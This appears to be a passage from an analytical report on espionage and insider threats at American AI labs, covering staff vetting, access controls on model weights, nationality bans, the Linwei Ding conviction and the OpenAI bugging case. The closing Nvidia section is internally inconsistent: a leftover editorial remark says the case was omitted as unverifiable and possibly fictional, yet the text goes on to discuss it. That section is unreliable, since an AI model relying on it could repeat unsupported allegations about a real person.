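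Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts more weight on controlling access. Security Level 5 is the highest in a set of security standards for AI systems and is meant to withstand attacks from the most capable governments. Nevo proposes that federal agencies develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, perhaps with exemptions from employment law, which have a precedent in nuclear regulation. Staff would also reach model weights only through controlled interfaces that limit how fast data can leave, and no single person could alter the weights alone. These controls work even if vetting misses someone, but they protect weights much better than ideas.

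Nevo also wants a clear procedure for employees to go to the government when someone threatens them. The brothers' personnel recommendations include no such procedure, which is odd given how much of their case concerns coercion. An engineer whose brother has just lost his job in China is more likely to report it if they expect help than if they expect to be dismissed. Fear of dismissal also gives the Chinese officer a second threat to use.

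### Exclusion by nationality

Some senators think vetting can't solve the problem. In January 2026, eleven Republicans urged the Energy Department to bar Chinese nationals from its national laboratories, where the government was starting a large AI program. Their letter, in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026) from Senator Tom Cotton's office, says the department approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal year 2024, not counting permanent residents, and that its counterintelligence office couldn't keep up. The senators added that China hides its ties to scientists and can compel even scientists without such ties. A follow-up letter from Senator Mike Lee's office (2026) says the laboratories formally employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025.

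The point about compulsion is the strongest, because no background check can rule out a threat that hasn't been made yet. But it applies equally to a naturalized American with parents in China, whom the ban would not cover. The ban would also remove thousands of people to stop a few, and the letter contains no estimate of how many have passed anything on. Its claim that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP" goes far beyond the evidence.

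A related bill would bar scientists from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the national laboratories unless the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies granted a waiver, according to Capitol Releases. In June 2026 the bill was stuck in committee, where Senator Mike Lee's office said Democrats were blocking it (*Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). Neither the bill nor the proposed ban would cover private AI companies.

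The Commerce Department briefly went further with one of those companies. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, which relied on a reportedly leaked text, this included Anthropic's own staff. Export law doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so within the United States the order mainly affected people on temporary visas. Because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality, it shut off both models for everyone. Its foreign staff lost access to the company's best models until the department lifted the order on June 30. The license requirement applied to Canadians and Chinese alike, and passing a background check didn't remove it.

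The order applied only to those two models, but Khawam and Schnabel warn that the government could do the same to any lab. They cite reporting by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected.

Government policy has also moved toward vetting. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to help AI developers guard against risks including insider threats. In a memorandum of June 6, 2026 (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), the president directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with personnel vetting. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the counterintelligence findings to itself and send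 the lab only a recommendation about access. That would ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules, but an employee could lose access, and perhaps a job, over evidence that neither the employee nor the lab had seen.

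## How did labs and commentators respond, and what have later cases shown?

In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that it was not entirely clear what the report's claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated" and did not reflect the company's current practices. The spokesperson added that a board committee oversaw a rigorous security program.

The claims came from a former OpenAI researcher, who had told the brothers about two security flaws that would let attackers with a government's resources steal model weights. According to Perrigo, someone had reported one of them on the company's internal Slack channels, but it went unaddressed for months.

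OpenAI may well have been right. A former employee can only describe the company as it was before they left, and researchers had told the brothers that security at the labs had improved somewhat over the previous year. OpenAI could hardly rebut the details, because the brothers had blacked them out. But fixing two technical flaws doesn't resolve the question of whom to hire. The spokesperson did not mention vetting or pressure on staff, and neither accepted nor denied that China had people inside the company.

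### What commentators took from the report

Gregory Allen, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that the labs were outmatched. He told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than those gangs. A company that criminals can hack is probably vulnerable to a government too. But a gang can hack a company without inside help, so Allen's example provides little evidence about the risk from employees.

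In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Arnold (2025) based a policy proposal on the report. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, argued for more secrecy in this case. He proposed sorting AI models by danger and leaving the low-risk ones unregulated. The government would treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. People who worked on them would need federal vetting and a clearance, and would take part in continuous security training and insider-threat programs.

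Harris and Harris reserve their strictest measures for a national project that may never exist. Arnold would apply his to a private company as soon as its model crossed a threshold, such as a certain ability to plan strategically or make decisions by itself. Non-citizens can't get clearances, so such a company could lose much of its research team just as the work became most important, a problem Arnold doesn't discuss.

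He also adds little new evidence about lab staff. He cites the report for the claim that Chinese spies probably already have access to the labs' critical secrets. His other evidence is the indictment of a Google engineer and the FBI's general warnings about Chinese theft, including a former director's statement that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for The Cognitive Revolution, accepted their account of the vulnerabilities but drew a very different lesson. He argued that the country should avoid a national project altogether because there would be too many vulnerabilities to fix, fixing them would do too much damage to core American values, and too much power would end up in a few hands. He preferred trying to rebuild trust with China, even if that was unlikely to succeed, and acknowledged that this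 might be naive.

Jeremie Harris said in the same interview that officials with firsthand experience of China see no possible deal under current circumstances. Any agreement would need a way to verify that both sides were complying, as the nuclear powers have managed with some success, but the hardware to do this for AI does not exist. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether someone can build that hardware in time. Labenz has a good argument against putting thousands of researchers under surveillance in a remote compound, but a weaker one against securing existing labs, because a government negotiating with China would still not want its companies' secrets to leak.

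In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Harris and Harris put most of the blame on the labs. But a lab has no intelligence service of its own, and it often can't learn that a foreign service has approached one of its engineers unless the engineer or the government tells it.

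### What the labs have done

The labs have hired many more people for counterintelligence work. Anthropic hired 9 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

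The figures, which count new hires rather than total staff, show that the two companies now spend significant sums on a problem that, by the brothers' account, many lab executives used to underestimate. They don't show that the report persuaded anyone. OpenAI had already put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024.

The labs have also restricted access to parts of their offices and hired security staff with government experience. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its buildings, according to a Financial Times investigation that Constantin (2026) summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025 spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents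 need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own employees, and told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly.

This would be a big change from the lax labs Aschenbrenner described in 2024. But the details come from the companies or people familiar with their plans. Anthropic says its vetting is strict, but an outsider can't tell from that whether it asks about relatives abroad, or what happens to an applicant who has some.

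Anthropic was more specific in the document it filed with regulators before its stock market listing in November 2026. It wrote that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined, which is close to what the brothers fear most. Anthropic described this pressure only as a possibility, and companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that anyone has pressured its staff.

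The two problems need different defenses. An ordinary background check has a good chance of exposing an applicant who is using someone else's name, but a researcher with genuine credentials who could be pressured through family in China will pass it.

### Linwei Ding

The clearest known case of an insider taking AI secrets from a large American company for China's benefit is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors announced four counts of trade-secret theft in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, and alleged that he had secretly worked for two Chinese technology companies while at Google. They later added charges of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him of both offenses in January 2026.

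Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, according to the first indictment. The files were about the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains its AI models. He copied the material into a note-taking program and turned the notes into PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google caught a later upload in December 2023, but discovered the earlier ones only after it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own startup.

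Under US law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government asked for them. The verdict against Ding therefore establishes more than ordinary commercial theft, but it does not establish that the MSS recruited or directed him.

The Ding case supports the brothers' view that the labs are unlikely to stop an insider. Google has more experience of Chinese hacking than almost any other company, and it still missed a year of uploads. Vetting before hiring would not have helped much, because Ding joined Google in 2019 and did not begin copying files until 2022. Regular questions about outside jobs and foreign companies might have helped.

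The Ding case does not test the report's claim about coercion, because prosecutors explained his actions by his wish to run a company, without relying on a threat to his family. It also does not test the claim about ten-minute secrets, because Ding took a large number of documents.

Court cases will nearly always involve acts that leave a record, such as uploads, though, because prosecutors need evidence. An engineer who explained one good idea to a friend over dinner would leave nothing for Google to find. So the lack of court cases about such conversations is weak evidence that they are rare.

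### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the complaint described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

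Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial starts on January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). The account below is mostly the prosecution's.

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the device and its origin. The room had no camera when someone planted the recorder, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, where he was not authorized to be. The company then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television in early October, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Investigators also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated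 recorder with live listening and an encrypted memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, as Moon reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). They also say his personal computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI, many of which may involve trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, quotes prosecutors as saying the recordings were made "throughout September 2026".

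OpenAI found the device about two days after someone installed it and had a suspect on film within another week, which is impressive. But if prosecutors are right about the recordings, the suspect had been making them for weeks before anyone noticed.

### Was a foreign government involved?

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also say he had booked one-way tickets home for himself and his family for October 12, and that the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets. After the airline canceled that flight, a member of the Saudi military rebooked his wife and son on another. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bond, whatever the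 amount, which the judge called problematic.

If the defense is right, some of this has an innocent explanation. Alfozan's lawyer says that the military man is married to a sister of Alfozan's wife and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Wall Street Journal. Governments sometimes help citizens in trouble abroad, though few offer unlimited help.

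The judge at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, then agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over. In October they had written that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

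The trial may not settle the question, because to convict him the jury needs to decide whether he intercepted conversations, or tried to, but not for whom. When prosecutors announced the arrest, the heads of the FBI and of US intelligence both presented it as a matter of national security, which was a much bigger claim than the one in the charge.

### What the OpenAI case means for the argument

If the allegations are true, the case supports the idea that talk inside a lab is worth stealing. But Harris and Harris worry about researchers who carry the best ideas in their heads, while Alfozan worked on OpenAI's product team and would have needed a listening device because he had no right to attend meetings in that room. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers saw the arrest as a reason for tighter controls on employees'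 access to sensitive information. Such controls would help, but they also give a determined insider a reason to try something riskier, so a lab has to search its meeting rooms as well as decide who may enter them.

The case provides no evidence for the brothers' account of Chinese coercion. Nobody has alleged a link to China, and prosecutors have described job offers and business interests, not threats to relatives. The brothers write that countries other than China have probably penetrated the labs, but they focus on China when they explain how a foreign service pressures researchers. A lab that vetted its staff mainly for family in China would have had no reason to examine a Saudi engineer more closely.

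Questions about foreign business would have been more useful. According to Bot Mutiny, CNBC described Alfozan as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm that lists a member of the royal family as a fellow partner. But under Khawam and Schnabel's vetting by role, someone on a product team might have faced only the basic check, which doesn't cover foreign business. This is a weakness of vetting by role, because a person with little official access can still walk past the room where the executives meet.

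### The affair at Nvidia

I've left out the third case, which concerns a chipmaker, because I can't verify its serious allegations about a real person. It would need reliable sources before going into a reference report. If it comes from a fictional scenario, the report should say so.

If the officials are right, the MSS got close to one of the most important people in the industry through a relationship, with no sign that it threatened anyone's family. Staff vetting would have been little use, since few employees can investigate the founder. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises concerns, the executive may already be too attached to listen. He thinks companies should teach executives to recognize manipulation and give other people a way to step in when an executive ignores a warning.
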